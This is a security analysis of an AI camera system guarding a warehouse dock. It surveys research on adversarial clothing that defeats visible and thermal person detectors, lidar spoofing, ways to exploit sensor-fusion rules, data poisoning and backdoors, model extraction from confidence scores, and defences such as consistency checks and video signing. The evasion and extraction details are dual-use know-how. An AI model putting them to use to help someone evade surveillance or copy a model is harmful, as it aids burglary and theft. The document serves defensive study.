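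The categories "confidentiality" and "integrity" are too coarse to describe the threats to each asset. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues split each category into four capabilities and keep availability as one, for a total of nine. The table lists them from strongest to weakest.

| Capability | What it allows | Example at the dock |
|---|---|---|
| Make arbitrary changes | Altering any part of the asset | An administrator's stolen password opens the whole footage archive to editing |
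| Inspect | Reading all of it | A thief copies the full table of arrival times |
| Make limited changes | Altering only a part, or only in certain ways | An intruder in one camera edits its frames but must keep them looking normal |
| Partially inspect | Reading a part | Somebody watches one of the two cameras |
| Influence | Affecting the asset through something related to it | Altered training footage changes the model |
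| Indirectly inspect | Inferring facts about it from its use or effects | Response times give clues to the model's structure |
| Contribute | Adding data without being able to read the rest | A passer-by walks through the picture |
| Withhold | Preventing access | A burglar cuts the server's power |
| Monitor | Seeing whether and how often somebody uses it | An eavesdropper cannot read the encrypted traffic but notices when it surges |

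Stronger capabilities usually include weaker ones. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues assume that somebody who can make arbitrary changes to an asset can also read and delete it. This is not always true, since an intruder may be able to overwrite an encrypted recording without being able to read it. They chose the assumption so that each danger stays in the analysis until analysts rule it out.

An attacker can also use one capability to gain another. Timing a model's answers at first allows only indirect inspection, but if the timings differ enough between architectures, the attacker may be able to work out the architecture completely. Software that always takes the same time to answer removes these differences.

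The ranking measures control, so it can mislead anyone who reads it as a measure of harm. "Contribute" is seventh of the nine, yet Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call it "uniquely prevalent, and devastating" for AI. In an ordinary database, a stranger who can add a record but read nothing is a fairly minor problem. A machine-learning model's behaviour depends on the records it is trained on, so an added record can change its output for everyone else. At the dock, the only way to remove this capability from passers-by is to switch off the cameras.

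### From a part to the whole

Attackers rarely control a whole asset. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues treat a capability over one part as a capability over the whole, though usually a weaker one. In their example, a dataset D combines data from two sources, D₁ and D₂. An attacker controls D₁ but has no access to D₂. People look at the data while labelling it, so the attacker's changes to D₁ must be subtle enough to escape their notice.

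At the dock, D might be 10,000 frames for the next model. Say 500 of them come from a lane camera that an attacker has taken over, and the developer collected the other 9,500. The attacker can make only limited changes to the 500 frames, because labellers would catch an obviously doctored picture, and can do nothing to the rest. The attacker can therefore only contribute to the dataset as a whole, adding up to 5% of its frames without seeing the others.

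If nobody looked at the frames, the attacker could make arbitrary changes to D₁, which would amount to limited changes to D under the rule that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give for raw data. The labellers therefore lower the attacker's power over the dataset by a step, even if they never catch anyone. The boundary between the two capabilities is blurry, though, because Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues count altering a subset of an asset as a limited change. D₁ is a subset of D, so another analyst could fairly put the attacker a step higher.

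The effect weakens again between the dataset and the model. An attacker who can rewrite the entire dataset still only influences the model's parameters, because the training software sets them. One who can only add data has even less influence, but it may be enough to plant a backdoor.

An attacker's options also depend on the stage. While the cloud service is collecting data, an attacker might alter the scene, disable the camera, exploit a flaw in the camera's software or change footage waiting to be uploaded. During training, the software only needs to read the dataset, so a well-designed service gives it no permission to write. Once the model is deployed, the dock's server holds the model but not the training data. An attacker may still be able to inspect that data indirectly, because the model has memorised some of it.

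### What an attack costs

An attack that takes a team of experts six months is less urgent than one that an amateur can carry out in an afternoon. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products, evaluators score the effort of *identification*, which means discovering how to do the attack, and of *exploitation*, which means carrying it out. Both scores depend on time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access to it and equipment. The identification score also depends on whether the attacker needs a sample of the product with its protections switched off.

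In the IMSS framework's version, each factor gets a standardised score from 0 to 8, and a higher total means a harder attack. An official evaluation would take the scores from the scheme's tables. The scores below are rough estimates on the same scale for two attacks on the dock. One is wearing the patterned jacket, assuming such a pattern works there at all. The other is tapping the wires inside the server to read the video while it is unencrypted.

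| Factor | Jacket: discover | Jacket: carry out | Wiretap: discover | Wiretap: carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Expertise | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Knowledge of the target | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Access to the target | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Equipment | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Unprotected sample | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| Total | 20 | 2 | 21 | 19 |

The jacket scores 22 in total and the wiretap 40, so the warehouse should worry about the jacket first. The separate totals for discovering and using each attack are more informative. Both attacks are about equally hard to discover, but once somebody has published the jacket's pattern, anyone with access to a fabric printer can use it, while the wiretap needs a skilled person inside the building every time. Adding the two totals together hides this difference, because somebody has to discover an attack only once.

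Tapping wires or taking chips apart requires possession of the device and often costly instruments. Wearing the jacket is also a physical attack but requires neither, so it is an exception to the common rule of thumb that physical attacks are expensive and network attacks are cheap.

Scores like these don't measure how much damage an attack does, so the warehouse has to weigh them against the value of the asset. A thief who wants money will probably give up once the effort exceeds the reward, but a dismissed employee with a grudge may not. The scores can also fall suddenly when somebody publishes a new method. Vassilev and colleagues warn that most defences for machine learning are supported only by experiments, not proofs, and may fail against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

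### The assets and the threats together

Any STRIDE threat can directly affect the model or any of the four data categories. Machine-learning attacks mostly enter through one asset and cause harm in another, so an analyst who examines one asset at a time can easily miss them. For instance, encrypting the training footage doesn't stop someone from learning about it through the model's answers. In the table, "way in" marks what the attacker manipulates or observes, and "harm" marks what goes wrong or leaks as a result. Outputs are harmed when they carry an inference, as an alarm does.

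| Threat | Property violated | Inputs | Outputs | Inferences | Training data | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Tampering | Integrity | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct |
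| Denial of service | Availability | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Evasion | Integrity | Way in | Harm | Harm | – | – |
| Energy-latency attack | Availability | Way in | Harm | Harm | – | – |
| Poisoning to ruin the model | Availability | – | Harm | Harm | Way in | Harm |
| Targeted poisoning | Integrity | – | Harm | Harm | Way in | Harm |
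| Backdoor poisoning | Integrity | Way in | Harm | Harm | Way in | Harm |
| Model poisoning | Integrity or availability | – | Harm | Harm | – | Way in and harm |
| Membership, attribute and property inference; model inversion | Confidentiality | Way in | – | Way in | Harm | – |
| Model extraction | Confidentiality | Way in | – | Way in | – | Harm |

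## Can an attacker fool the sensors, and do extra sensors help?

Anyone can change an input to the dock's model by walking in front of the camera. A more skilled burglar could tamper with the camera, its software or the cable to the server. The table below follows one frame from the scene to the model. It assumes the camera signs each frame as soon as its software reads it from the image chip, so the server can detect later changes.

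| Point of attack | What an attacker could do at the dock | Would the signature expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical scene | Wear the patterned jacket, or hang a photograph of the empty dock in front of the lens | No |
| Sensing hardware | Dazzle the image chip or inject a false signal into it | No |
| Device driver | Replace a frame before the camera signs it | No |
| Camera's local storage | Edit frames on the memory card | Yes |
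| Network | Substitute other frames on the way to the server | Yes |
| Server memory | Change a frame after the server has checked its signature | No |

A *device driver* is the software that reads data from a piece of hardware, here the image chip. An intruder who controls the driver can feed the camera false pictures, and the camera will sign them. A camera that signs frames only when it sends them would also sign frames edited on the memory card, so signing should happen as close to the image chip as possible. The signature also has to cover the time or a running frame number. Otherwise an attacker on the network could resend old frames with their valid signatures.

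A frame that passes the check is authentic, meaning that it came from this camera and nobody has changed it since. The scene may still be false. If somebody hangs a photograph in front of the lens, the camera records the photograph instead of the burglar. With the patterned jacket, the scene is real and only the model misreads it. A guard who watched the recording the next morning would see a burglar in an odd jacket, so the police could still use the footage.

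### Fooling one sensor

Clothes printed with patterns that fool an ordinary camera don't work on a thermal one, according to *AdvDyn* (2026). The pattern changes the light that a garment reflects, but a thermal sensor measures the heat it gives off. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) instead describes clothes with squares of aerogel, a very light insulator, on the inside. The squares look black in a thermal image, and software chose their positions. The clothes defeated YOLOv9, a widely used object detector, in 80% of indoor tests and 77% of outdoor ones.

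Much of the research on deceiving sensor hardware comes from work on self-driving cars and concerns *lidar*, which measures distance from the reflections of laser pulses. The dock has no lidar, but a driverless forklift might. An attacker can aim a laser at the lidar to add false reflections or remove real ones. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey, describes a test in which both vehicles moved at about 5 km/h and somebody aimed the laser by hand. Hiding an object worked in 94.1% of attempts, and adding a false one worked in 78.9%. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used electromagnetic interference, which needs less careful aiming but only worked within about four metres. The interference hid a target in 436 of 500 frames from a car moving at less than 10 km/h.

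Later attacks mislead a vehicle about its own position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) shifted the estimated position of a real ground vehicle by several metres. Adding false points worked better than removing real ones in simulation but worse on the real vehicle, partly because the laser could reach only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 layers. This difference is a good reason for caution about attacks that have only worked in simulation. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which also used real hardware, achieved nearly 100% success against three positioning algorithms.

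Microphones are probably easier to deceive, because an attacker needs only a loudspeaker. A recording of breaking glass could trigger an alarm, and a running lorry engine could drown out footsteps. Microphone circuits can also distort strong ultrasound into lower frequencies, so an attacker may be able to inject a sound that nobody at the dock can hear. Most research on fused systems covers cameras combined with lidar, radar or thermal sensors, so how much a microphone adds is less clear.

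### The arithmetic of a second sensor

Suppose the detector on the dock's camera misses 5% of people and gives a false alarm in 2% of checks on an empty dock, while the detector on the thermal sensor misses 10% and gives a false alarm in 3%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

If the server raises an alarm when either detector fires, it misses a person only when both fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of the time. But false alarms on an empty dock rise to 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 = 4.94%, because either detector can trigger one. If the server requires both detectors to fire, false alarms fall to 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.06%, but it misses 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5% of people.

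An attacker can now blind a detector, so that it never fires, or trigger it, so that it always does.

| Situation | Either fires: misses | Either fires: false alarms | Both fire: misses | Both fire: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.5% | 4.94% | 14.5% | 0.06% |
| Camera blinded | 10% | 3% | 100% | 0% |
| Thermal sensor blinded | 5% | 2% | 100% | 0% |
| Camera triggered | 0% | 100% | 10% | 3% |
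| Thermal sensor triggered | 0% | 100% | 5% | 2% |
| Both blinded | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The fusion rule, which combines the signals from two detectors, determines which attack is easy. If both detectors must fire to raise the alarm, a burglar only has to blind one of them to get in unnoticed. If either is enough, the burglar has to blind both, but a vandal can set off the alarm by triggering one. False alarms can also help a burglar, because a guard who has answered twenty in a week may ignore the next one.

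A third detector allows a compromise in which the system raises an alarm when any two of the three fire. If an attacker blinds the third detector, both of the others must fire, and the miss rate is 14.5%. If the attacker triggers it instead, either of the others is enough, and the false alarm rate is 4.94%. These figures don't depend on the third detector's own error rates, so an attacker who controls only that detector can do limited damage. An attacker who controls two of the three can still trigger or suppress the alarm at will.

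### How detectors combine sensors

Many real detectors don't apply a rule as simple as "either" or "both". *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) distinguishes *early fusion*, which combines the sensor data before looking for objects, from *late fusion*, which combines the results of separate detectors. The arithmetic above describes late fusion. In early fusion, a network usually learns from examples how much each sensor should count, so nobody has chosen the rule and its weakness may be hard to find. The paper reviews 48 studies of attacks on the sensing systems of self-driving cars, only a few of which attacked the fusion.

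An extra sensor can make a detector easier to fool. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021) found that adding camera images to a lidar detector made it more vulnerable, because the successful attacks mostly exploited the images. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that blurring the camera image, even at the mildest of three levels, cut the performance of camera-radar object detectors by about 20%.

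### One object against two sensors

Simulated attacks have fooled a camera and lidar together, which weakens the usual argument for fusion, that an attacker can't deceive every sensor at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) were the first to test this argument for self-driving cars, in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector and changed the shape of ordinary objects such as a traffic cone, since shape affects both the camera picture and the lidar's reflections. In simulations based on 100 real driving scenes for each type of object, the detector missed the altered objects more than 90% of the time. A simulated car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

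In smaller physical tests, a real car's lidar missed a 3D-printed object in 107 of 108 frames, and in a miniature set-up both sensors missed it at 85–90% of 20 positions. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a later study used a single object to attack camera, lidar and radar together.

The most relevant experiment for the dock is by Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*. They made a shirt and trousers from printed fabric and thin aluminium film. Each 25-millimetre square has either a printed colour to mislead the camera or film to change the thermal image. Five volunteers wore these and other clothes indoors and outdoors, while a phone and a thermal camera recorded 5,220 pairs of images from every angle at distances of 2 to 15 metres.

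| Detector | Missed in ordinary clothes | Missed in the special outfit |
|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15.2% | 73.5% |
| Fusion at an intermediate stage | 19.6% | 76.5% |
| Late fusion | 15.3% | 79.2% |
| Visible light only | 9.4% | 61.2% |
| Thermal only | 11.6% | 64.4% |

The fused detectors did worse than the single-sensor ones, even when people wore ordinary clothes. Fusion may not be the reason, because the single-sensor detectors used a different model.

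The last two rows estimate how two simple rules would perform if the errors of the visible and thermal detectors were independent. If an alarm from either detector were enough, the system would miss someone wearing the burglar's outfit in 0.612 × 0.644 = 39% of images, compared with about 1% for ordinary clothes. If both detectors had to raise an alarm, it would miss them in 86%, compared with 20%. The 39% is probably too low, because an angle or distance that hides the wearer from one detector may well hide them from the other. Of these two rules, accepting an alarm from either detector is still clearly better against this outfit.

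These miss rates are per image, and they overstate a burglar's chance of crossing the dock undetected, because a system that needs only one detection to raise an alarm gets many attempts. The test images were one second apart. If the misses were independent, a person the detector missed in 79.2% of images would go undetected in ten consecutive images only about 10% of the time (0.792¹⁰). Consecutive images look alike, so the true chance is higher, perhaps much higher.

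Zhu and colleagues designed these outfits with full knowledge of the detectors. In simulation, a pattern designed for one type of fusion sometimes failed against another. One designed for the early-fusion detector succeeded 99% of the time against intermediate fusion but only 11% of the time against late fusion. They then designed a single pattern against several types at once. It succeeded at least 96% of the time against the detectors used to design it and 76–99% of the time against four others. A burglar therefore may not need to know how the warehouse's system combines its sensors.

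An outfit covered in coloured squares and metal film might attract a guard's attention. In *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe a T-shirt they made that looks plain black until the wearer switches on its heating pads. At about 30 °C the black dye turns transparent and reveals a pattern, while the warm pads disturb the thermal image. The change takes 50 seconds. They report success rates above 80% in real surroundings, up to 30 metres away and within a viewing angle of 35 degrees. In digital tests of the visible pattern on a standard set of photographs, the success rates were much lower, between 38% and 54%.

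*Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) automates the design of such objects. In simulation, a language model repeatedly edits a text description of a pedestrian, for example by changing the clothes or adding a bag. Other software turns the text into a three-dimensional figure and places it 5 to 15 metres in front of a car. Two detectors, one using only a camera and the other using both camera and lidar, then return confidence scores, which guide the next edit. The attacker needs no other knowledge of the detectors and makes 800 queries for each scene.

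After these edits, the camera detector missed the figure in 68% of trials, the fusion detector missed it in 96%, and both missed it in 64%. For ordinary generated pedestrians, the rates were 5%, 20% and 1%. The two detectors' errors look almost independent in both cases, since 5% of 20% is 1% and 68% of 96% is about 65%. Multiplying the two miss rates still gives roughly the rate at which both detectors fail, but the edited figure has raised both miss rates. Independent errors on ordinary pedestrians therefore don't show how a pair of sensors will perform against an attacker who has prepared for both.

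The attack relies on confidence scores, which is another reason to keep them inside the dock's server. That may not be enough, because an attacker could practise on other detectors. When Li and colleagues replaced one of the two detectors without redesigning the figure, both detectors still missed it in 54–66% of trials. However, nobody has built these figures. The fusion detector also missed 20% of ordinary figures, which suggests that it already had some trouble with simulated people.

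The dock's door contact helps because clothes don't affect it. A burglar might defeat the switch with a magnet, but that is a separate attack that has to happen at the door. For the warehouse, the number of sensors matters less than whether one trick could work on all of them.

### Making two sensors agree on something false

An attacker can also make the system detect an object that isn't there. Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated this in *Cross-Modal Phantom* by inserting a picture of a car or pedestrian into the camera image and a group of points at the matching position in the lidar data, 20 to 40 metres ahead of the vehicle. The system reported the false object in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5%).

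The result is better evidence of how the detector behaves than of whether the attack is practical. The inserted objects came from real recordings, so a detector that works well should report them. A real attacker would have to produce the signals with an infrared projector and a lidar spoofer, aimed at the same place within the same fraction of a second while the car moves, which Khan and Hasan did not attempt. It is also unclear how much the false picture contributed, because PointPillars, the network that makes the final detection, is normally a lidar detector.

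### Checking whether the sensors agree

A *consistency check* compares results that should match and raises a warning when they don't. At the dock, the server could report any warm human shape that is missing from the camera picture. A burglar in aerogel clothing would cause the opposite mismatch, a person in the camera picture with no matching warm shape. The check can't catch an object that deceives both sensors, because their results would still match.

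Even an obvious mismatch between sensors can be hard to interpret. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes an attack that uses mirrors to redirect a lidar's beam, so that the lidar misses real objects or detects false ones. The camera shows nothing where the lidar detects a false object, but cameras also miss real objects in poor light or behind obstacles. Software that ignored every object detected only by the lidar would eventually ignore a real one.

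A single camera shows direction much better than distance, and the *frustum attack* exploits this. The attacker moves a pedestrian's lidar points further away along the camera's line of sight, so that they still line up with the person in the picture. The attack is named after the wedge of space behind a rectangle in the image. In a test described in *Safety in Embodied AI*, it defeated all eight detection algorithms, including some that fused camera and lidar data. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (2025) proposes a defence that compares relationships between objects, such as which ones are near each other. In its case studies, this detected a moved pedestrian and a moved van, but a few examples don't establish how often the method would fail or how many false warnings it would give on a busy road. A second camera at a different angle would also make the attack harder.

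Other checks look for inconsistencies within the camera data. *AD²* (2026) compares three cameras with overlapping views over two successive moments, assuming that an attack will disturb one view or moment more than the others. This could catch an attack on one camera's data. It may be less effective against a burglar who wears the outfit from the start, since the detector misses the burglar consistently.

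*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares two models running on the same picture. One draws boxes around objects, and the other labels the pixels that belong to each object. Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos (2026), in *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques*, describe a version that checks whether most of the pixels inside each box have the same label. Attacks often lowered this agreement even when the detector's overall accuracy remained fairly high. But if the first model misses a burglar completely, there is no box to check, so the server would also have to look for person-shaped groups of pixels without a box.

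### Cleaning the input and training against attacks

*Input purification* means trying to remove an attack from the data before running the model. It can be as simple as compressing the image, or it can involve a second model that finds and covers suspicious patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 patch defences, most of which work roughly this way. It measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both how many people a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct.

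Patches that hide people reduced the average score of 11 detectors to about 31. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to about 77, though only to 56 in its worst case. Another defence did almost as well on average but needed about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a dock camera recording 30 frames a second. In tests with printed patches, the defences did worst when the patch roughly faced the camera, as it would when a burglar approached the camera.

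Those scores are for attackers who ignore the defence. Zheng and colleagues tested *adaptive attacks*, which take the defence into account, and found that they could substantially bypass existing defences. Defences with complex or partly random models held up relatively well, as did those that look for properties common to all patches. If a supplier quotes only the first kind of result, the warehouse won't know how well the defence handles adaptive attacks, which should worry it most.

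In *adversarial training*, developers add attack examples with the correct labels to the training data. Zhu and colleagues tried this and seven other defences, including several kinds of purification, against their outfit. All eight had some effect, but the attack still succeeded at least 70% of the time. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* had already found that false objects, the opposite problem, were particularly hard to remove when they were distant, because part of the error came from matching camera pixels to the wrong lidar points.

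### Falling back on another sensor

If the camera appears unreliable, the server can use the thermal sensor instead. Pikoulis and colleagues tested this fallback by adding random noise to visible and infrared images. When the two detectors produced overlapping boxes, the system was meant to keep the infrared one, though another passage of the report describes the reverse. The system kept unmatched boxes from either sensor.

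| Detector under noise | Share of objects found | Share of detections that were correct | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 59.8% | 60.2% | 20.3 |
| Infrared | 91.2% | 66.5% | 27.5 |
| Combined | 93.3% | 51.8% | 28.4 |

The combined system is much better than the visible detector but hardly better than infrared alone. It finds slightly more objects, but almost half of its detections are wrong, roughly as expected when a detection by either sensor counts. A patch that Pikoulis and colleagues designed to defeat both sensors also suppressed the combined system's detections, although it affected the infrared detector less than the visible one.

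The experiment also assumes that every image is under attack, so it doesn't test how a system decides when to distrust a sensor. An attacker could target that decision too. A burglar in aerogel clothing could dazzle the dock's camera so that the server falls back on the thermal sensor, the only one the clothing can fool. The server should therefore alert the guard whenever it loses a camera, even if the thermal sensor detects nobody on the dock.

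## What protection do outputs and inferences need?

A burglar who gets into the dock's server can delete the recording and cancel the alarm, which is easier than fooling the sensors. The recording is an output, a compressed video clip that the server stores. An inference is a conclusion that the model draws from a frame of that clip, such as "This person is employee 214, confidence 0.93." The clip mainly needs proof that nobody has changed it. The inference needs the same proof, but it may also have been wrong when the server produced it.

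Like the table of lorry arrivals, a log of named people can be more sensitive than the footage it came from. Suppose 40 workers each pass the door six times a day, 250 days a year, and the server writes 100 bytes for each passage. The year's log has 60,000 lines and, at 6 megabytes, is small enough to email. A thief could search it in seconds to find out when any worker arrives or who takes breaks together. To get the same facts from the footage, the thief would have to recognise 40 strangers in a year of video.

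Errors in an inference are also harder to notice than damage to a clip, which is usually visible, because a false line in the log looks just like a true one. If the model names the wrong person in 1% of passages, the log gains 600 false lines a year. The scores aren't probabilities, so they don't reliably identify the false lines. Employee 214 may only learn of a mistake when a manager asks why they were at the dock at three in the morning. The server should therefore store the time, the camera, the model version, the threshold and a hash of the frame with each inference, and sign the whole record. Anyone who doubts the inference can then find the frame and look at it.

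### Signing video at the camera

The *Media Signing Specification* (2026) from ONVIF, an industry body that sets standards for networked security cameras, defines a common way for cameras to sign video. It covers two widely used compression formats, H.264 and H.265, which both divide video into groups of pictures. Each group starts with a complete picture, and the frames after it mostly record what has changed. Suppose the dock camera starts a new group every 60 frames, or two seconds. It signs each group in five steps.

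1. The camera hashes the compressed data of the complete picture. Call the result *h*.
2. It hashes each later frame *F* and then hashes that result together with *h*, which gives H(*h*, H(*F*)). Each frame's hash therefore also depends on the complete picture.
3. It lists these hashes in a small document, with the group's start and end times, a running number and the hash of the previous group's first picture.
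4. It hashes the document and signs the result with a private key.
5. It inserts the document and the signature into the video as an extra frame, which ordinary players ignore.

The running number and the link to the previous group show if somebody has removed or moved a group. With one 32-byte hash per frame, the list adds only 960 bytes a second, less than 0.2% of the compressed video at the data rates that Booth and colleagues assume.

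To check a clip, software recomputes the hashes and reports one of four results: authentic, authentic with missing parts, not signed, or not authentic. It also needs the camera maker's root certificate, the starting point for proving whose key signed the video. ONVIF doesn't supply these certificates, so a court would have to get the right one from a source it trusts.

A result of "authentic with missing parts" needs care because either a bad network connection or a burglar's accomplice who deletes ten frames can cause it. An accomplice could also remove all the signatures, which would change the result to "not signed", so the warehouse should treat unsigned footage from a camera that normally signs as suspicious.

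The method doesn't cover sound, and cameras leave some auxiliary data unhashed even though ONVIF acknowledges that this data can affect how the video looks. The signature for a group arrives only after the group has ended, so the last seconds of an exported clip may be unsigned. A guard who exports a clip should therefore let it run a little past the incident.

A smart camera that runs its own model could in principle sign its inferences along with the video. The ONVIF specification still explains how to add a manufacturer's own data to the signed stream, but its revision history lists the data field this requires as removed. Until ONVIF resolves this inconsistency, signing inferences separately is safer.

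Media signing cannot detect changes made before the camera compresses the video, because the camera hashes the compressed frames. If an intruder substituted pictures in the device driver, the camera would sign those too. ONVIF's FAQ page, *Media Signing Add-on*, therefore overstates the protection when it calls the method proof that video is unaltered since it left the camera's sensor.

Adoption has barely begun. ONVIF (2026) announced a release candidate on 26 August and expects to finish the specification at the end of the year, so no product can claim conformance yet. Some camera makers have their own schemes. Axis publishes open-source software that ties each signature to the camera's unique ID. Its *Signed Video* documentation describes signing as a setting, so an installer has to make sure it is on. A competing standard may also emerge. *Trustworthy Authentication Mechanism for Video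 Coding at an Elementary Stream Level* (Pfaff, Sühring and colleagues, 2025) describes a signing method from the Joint Video Experts Team, which develops video-compression standards.

### Recording edits in a manifest

Suppose the warehouse's insurer asks for the clip. The warehouse cuts out 90 seconds, blurs a driver's face and saves the result at a lower resolution. The edits are honest, but the blurring and resizing change the compressed data, so the camera's signature no longer matches. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* describes the same problem in photojournalism, where routine adjustments change a file's digital fingerprint without changing the facts of the scene.

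The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit standards body, publishes *Content Credentials*, a standard for recording such edits. The standard puts data's *provenance*, a verifiable record of where it came from and what somebody did to it, in a *manifest*. The warehouse's editing software would build the manifest as follows.

1. The software writes *assertions*, which are statements about the file. One lists the edits, another names the original clip as an *ingredient*, and a third contains a hash of the finished file.
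2. It refers to all the assertions in a *claim*.
3. It signs the claim with a private key, which produces the *claim signature*.
4. It embeds the assertions, claim and signature in the file.

If the insurer later crops the clip with software that supports the standard, that software adds a second manifest and keeps the first.

C2PA advises making a manifest only at significant moments, such as an export, because signing takes some effort. ONVIF's method therefore seems a better fit for a camera that records all day. However, C2PA has supported live video since version 2.3. SVTA's *VSI/EMSG Validation*, documentation from a streaming-industry group, describes one way to do this, in which the start of the stream carries the full manifest and a set of temporary keys, and each later segment carries only a small signature. ONVIF also joined C2PA as a liaison member in 2025, according to Security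 Today's *ONVIF, C2PA Announce Collaboration to Strengthen Trust in Digital Video* (2025).

A signed assertion can still be false. The insurer can confirm that the warehouse's software recorded a cut and a blur, but not that these were the only changes. Under C2PA's rules, software that checks an edited file cannot check the original's content hash, because the edited file no longer contains the original content. The warehouse should therefore keep the signed original until the insurance claim is closed.

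The insurer also has to check who signed the credentials. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes "valid" credentials, which nobody has altered, from "trusted" ones, whose signer is also on C2PA's list. A forger could get a "valid" result by signing with their own certificate. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance programme. C2PA also reports more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications, but the conformance figures are a better guide for a buyer because makers outside the programme only vouch for themselves.

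### What survives editing, and what a court can check

| What happens to the clip | Camera's ONVIF signature | C2PA manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Still verifies | Still verifies |
| Shorter clip, not recompressed | Still verifies if the export keeps the signature data, except perhaps the last seconds | Old content hash fails; the software has to add a new manifest |
| Transcoding (recompressing the video) | Fails or disappears | Old content hash fails; a new manifest can record the change |
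| Cropping the picture or blurring a face | Fails or disappears, because both require recompression | Old content hash fails; a new manifest can record the change |
| Software that strips extra data | "Not signed" | "No Content Credentials found" |

If a picture loses its manifest, an invisible watermark in the picture or a fingerprint computed from it may lead to a stored copy. C2PA warns that attackers can defeat watermarks and that fingerprint matches are only probable, so these methods help find the manifest but don't replace the signature.

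C2PA allows an assertion to contain a small preview picture of an ingredient, so a clip with a blurred face could carry a preview of the same face unblurred. The warehouse can remove that assertion if the manifest records the removal, but it may not remove the list of edits or the content hash. The person redacting the clip also has to check the file for inferences, since a label such as "employee 214" could still identify a worker whose face is blurred.

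A court that has the original clip and the maker's certificate can check that the camera's key signed these frames and that they are complete and in order. It can also read the time the camera recorded, but it cannot tell whether the camera's clock was right or what happened just before the clip began. ONVIF presents signing as a supplement to the usual chain of custody, the record of who has held a piece of evidence.

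An auditor with access to the whole archive can also work out how much is missing. The camera produces one group every two seconds, or 43,200 running numbers a day, so a gap of 600 numbers means that 20 minutes are missing.

Old recordings are also harder to verify because certificates expire. ONVIF advises checking the certificate against the claimed recording date instead of today's date. This is sensible for genuine footage, but someone with a stolen, expired key could sign a new forgery and backdate it. A C2PA manifest can include a time stamp from an independent authority, which proves that the clip existed by that time. This is a good reason to export important footage soon after an incident.

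### Who may see recordings and inferences

*Role-based access control* limits who can watch a clip, which a signature doesn't do. It attaches permissions to jobs instead of individuals, so when a guard moves to another job, the administrator changes one entry and the old permissions disappear. The dock might use the following rules.

| Role | Video | Identities and scores | Export |
|---|---|---|---|
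| Guard | Live, plus the last hour | Current alarms, without scores | No |
| Investigator | Stored footage for an open case | Those in the same case | With a second person's approval |
| Integrator | Test pictures during repairs | No | No |
| Model developer | No | Accuracy totals only | No |
| Auditor | Signature checks | Access log and sampled records | No |

The server should log every viewing, search and export under a personal login. Searches need logging because an investigator who looks up employee 214 every evening may be stalking a colleague, even if each search looks routine. The log needs protection from the people it records, so the server should copy it at once to a machine that they can't alter.

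Encryption protects the video in storage and in transit, but not while a device is using it. The server has to decrypt the stream to run the model. If a guard watches on a phone, the server decrypts the recording again and re-encrypts it for transmission, and the phone decrypts it for display. An intruder who controls the server or the phone can read the video there, however strong the encryption is elsewhere. Separate keys for the footage and the identity log at least prevent one stolen key from decrypting both.

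The camera's signature remains valid after encryption and decryption, because decryption restores exactly the same compressed data. Sending a smaller picture to the guard's phone requires transcoding, which changes that data, so the guard's copy can't serve as the signed original.

A retention limit reduces what a thief can steal. Break-ins at video archives have exposed recordings from many sites at once. The limit also has to cover inferences, exports and backups. If a warehouse deletes footage after 30 days but keeps its identity log for a year, most of the log can't be checked against the footage, and an employee has no way to disprove an old entry. It would be fairer to delete names along with the footage and keep only totals, with an exception for clips that an insurer or a court needs.

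### Copying a model through its answers

Anyone who can send the model pictures and read its inferences may be able to train a copy on the answers. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), attackers use earlier answers to choose more informative inputs, so they need fewer queries. The same access can also leak training data through membership inference and model inversion.

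Common advice is to return only the label, such as "person", and hide the confidence score. A simple model shows why this should help. Suppose the model takes three numbers, computes *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *b*, and reports the score *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). An attacker who sees *p* can calculate *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Each query gives one equation with four unknowns, the three weights and *b*, so four well-chosen queries reveal the whole model.

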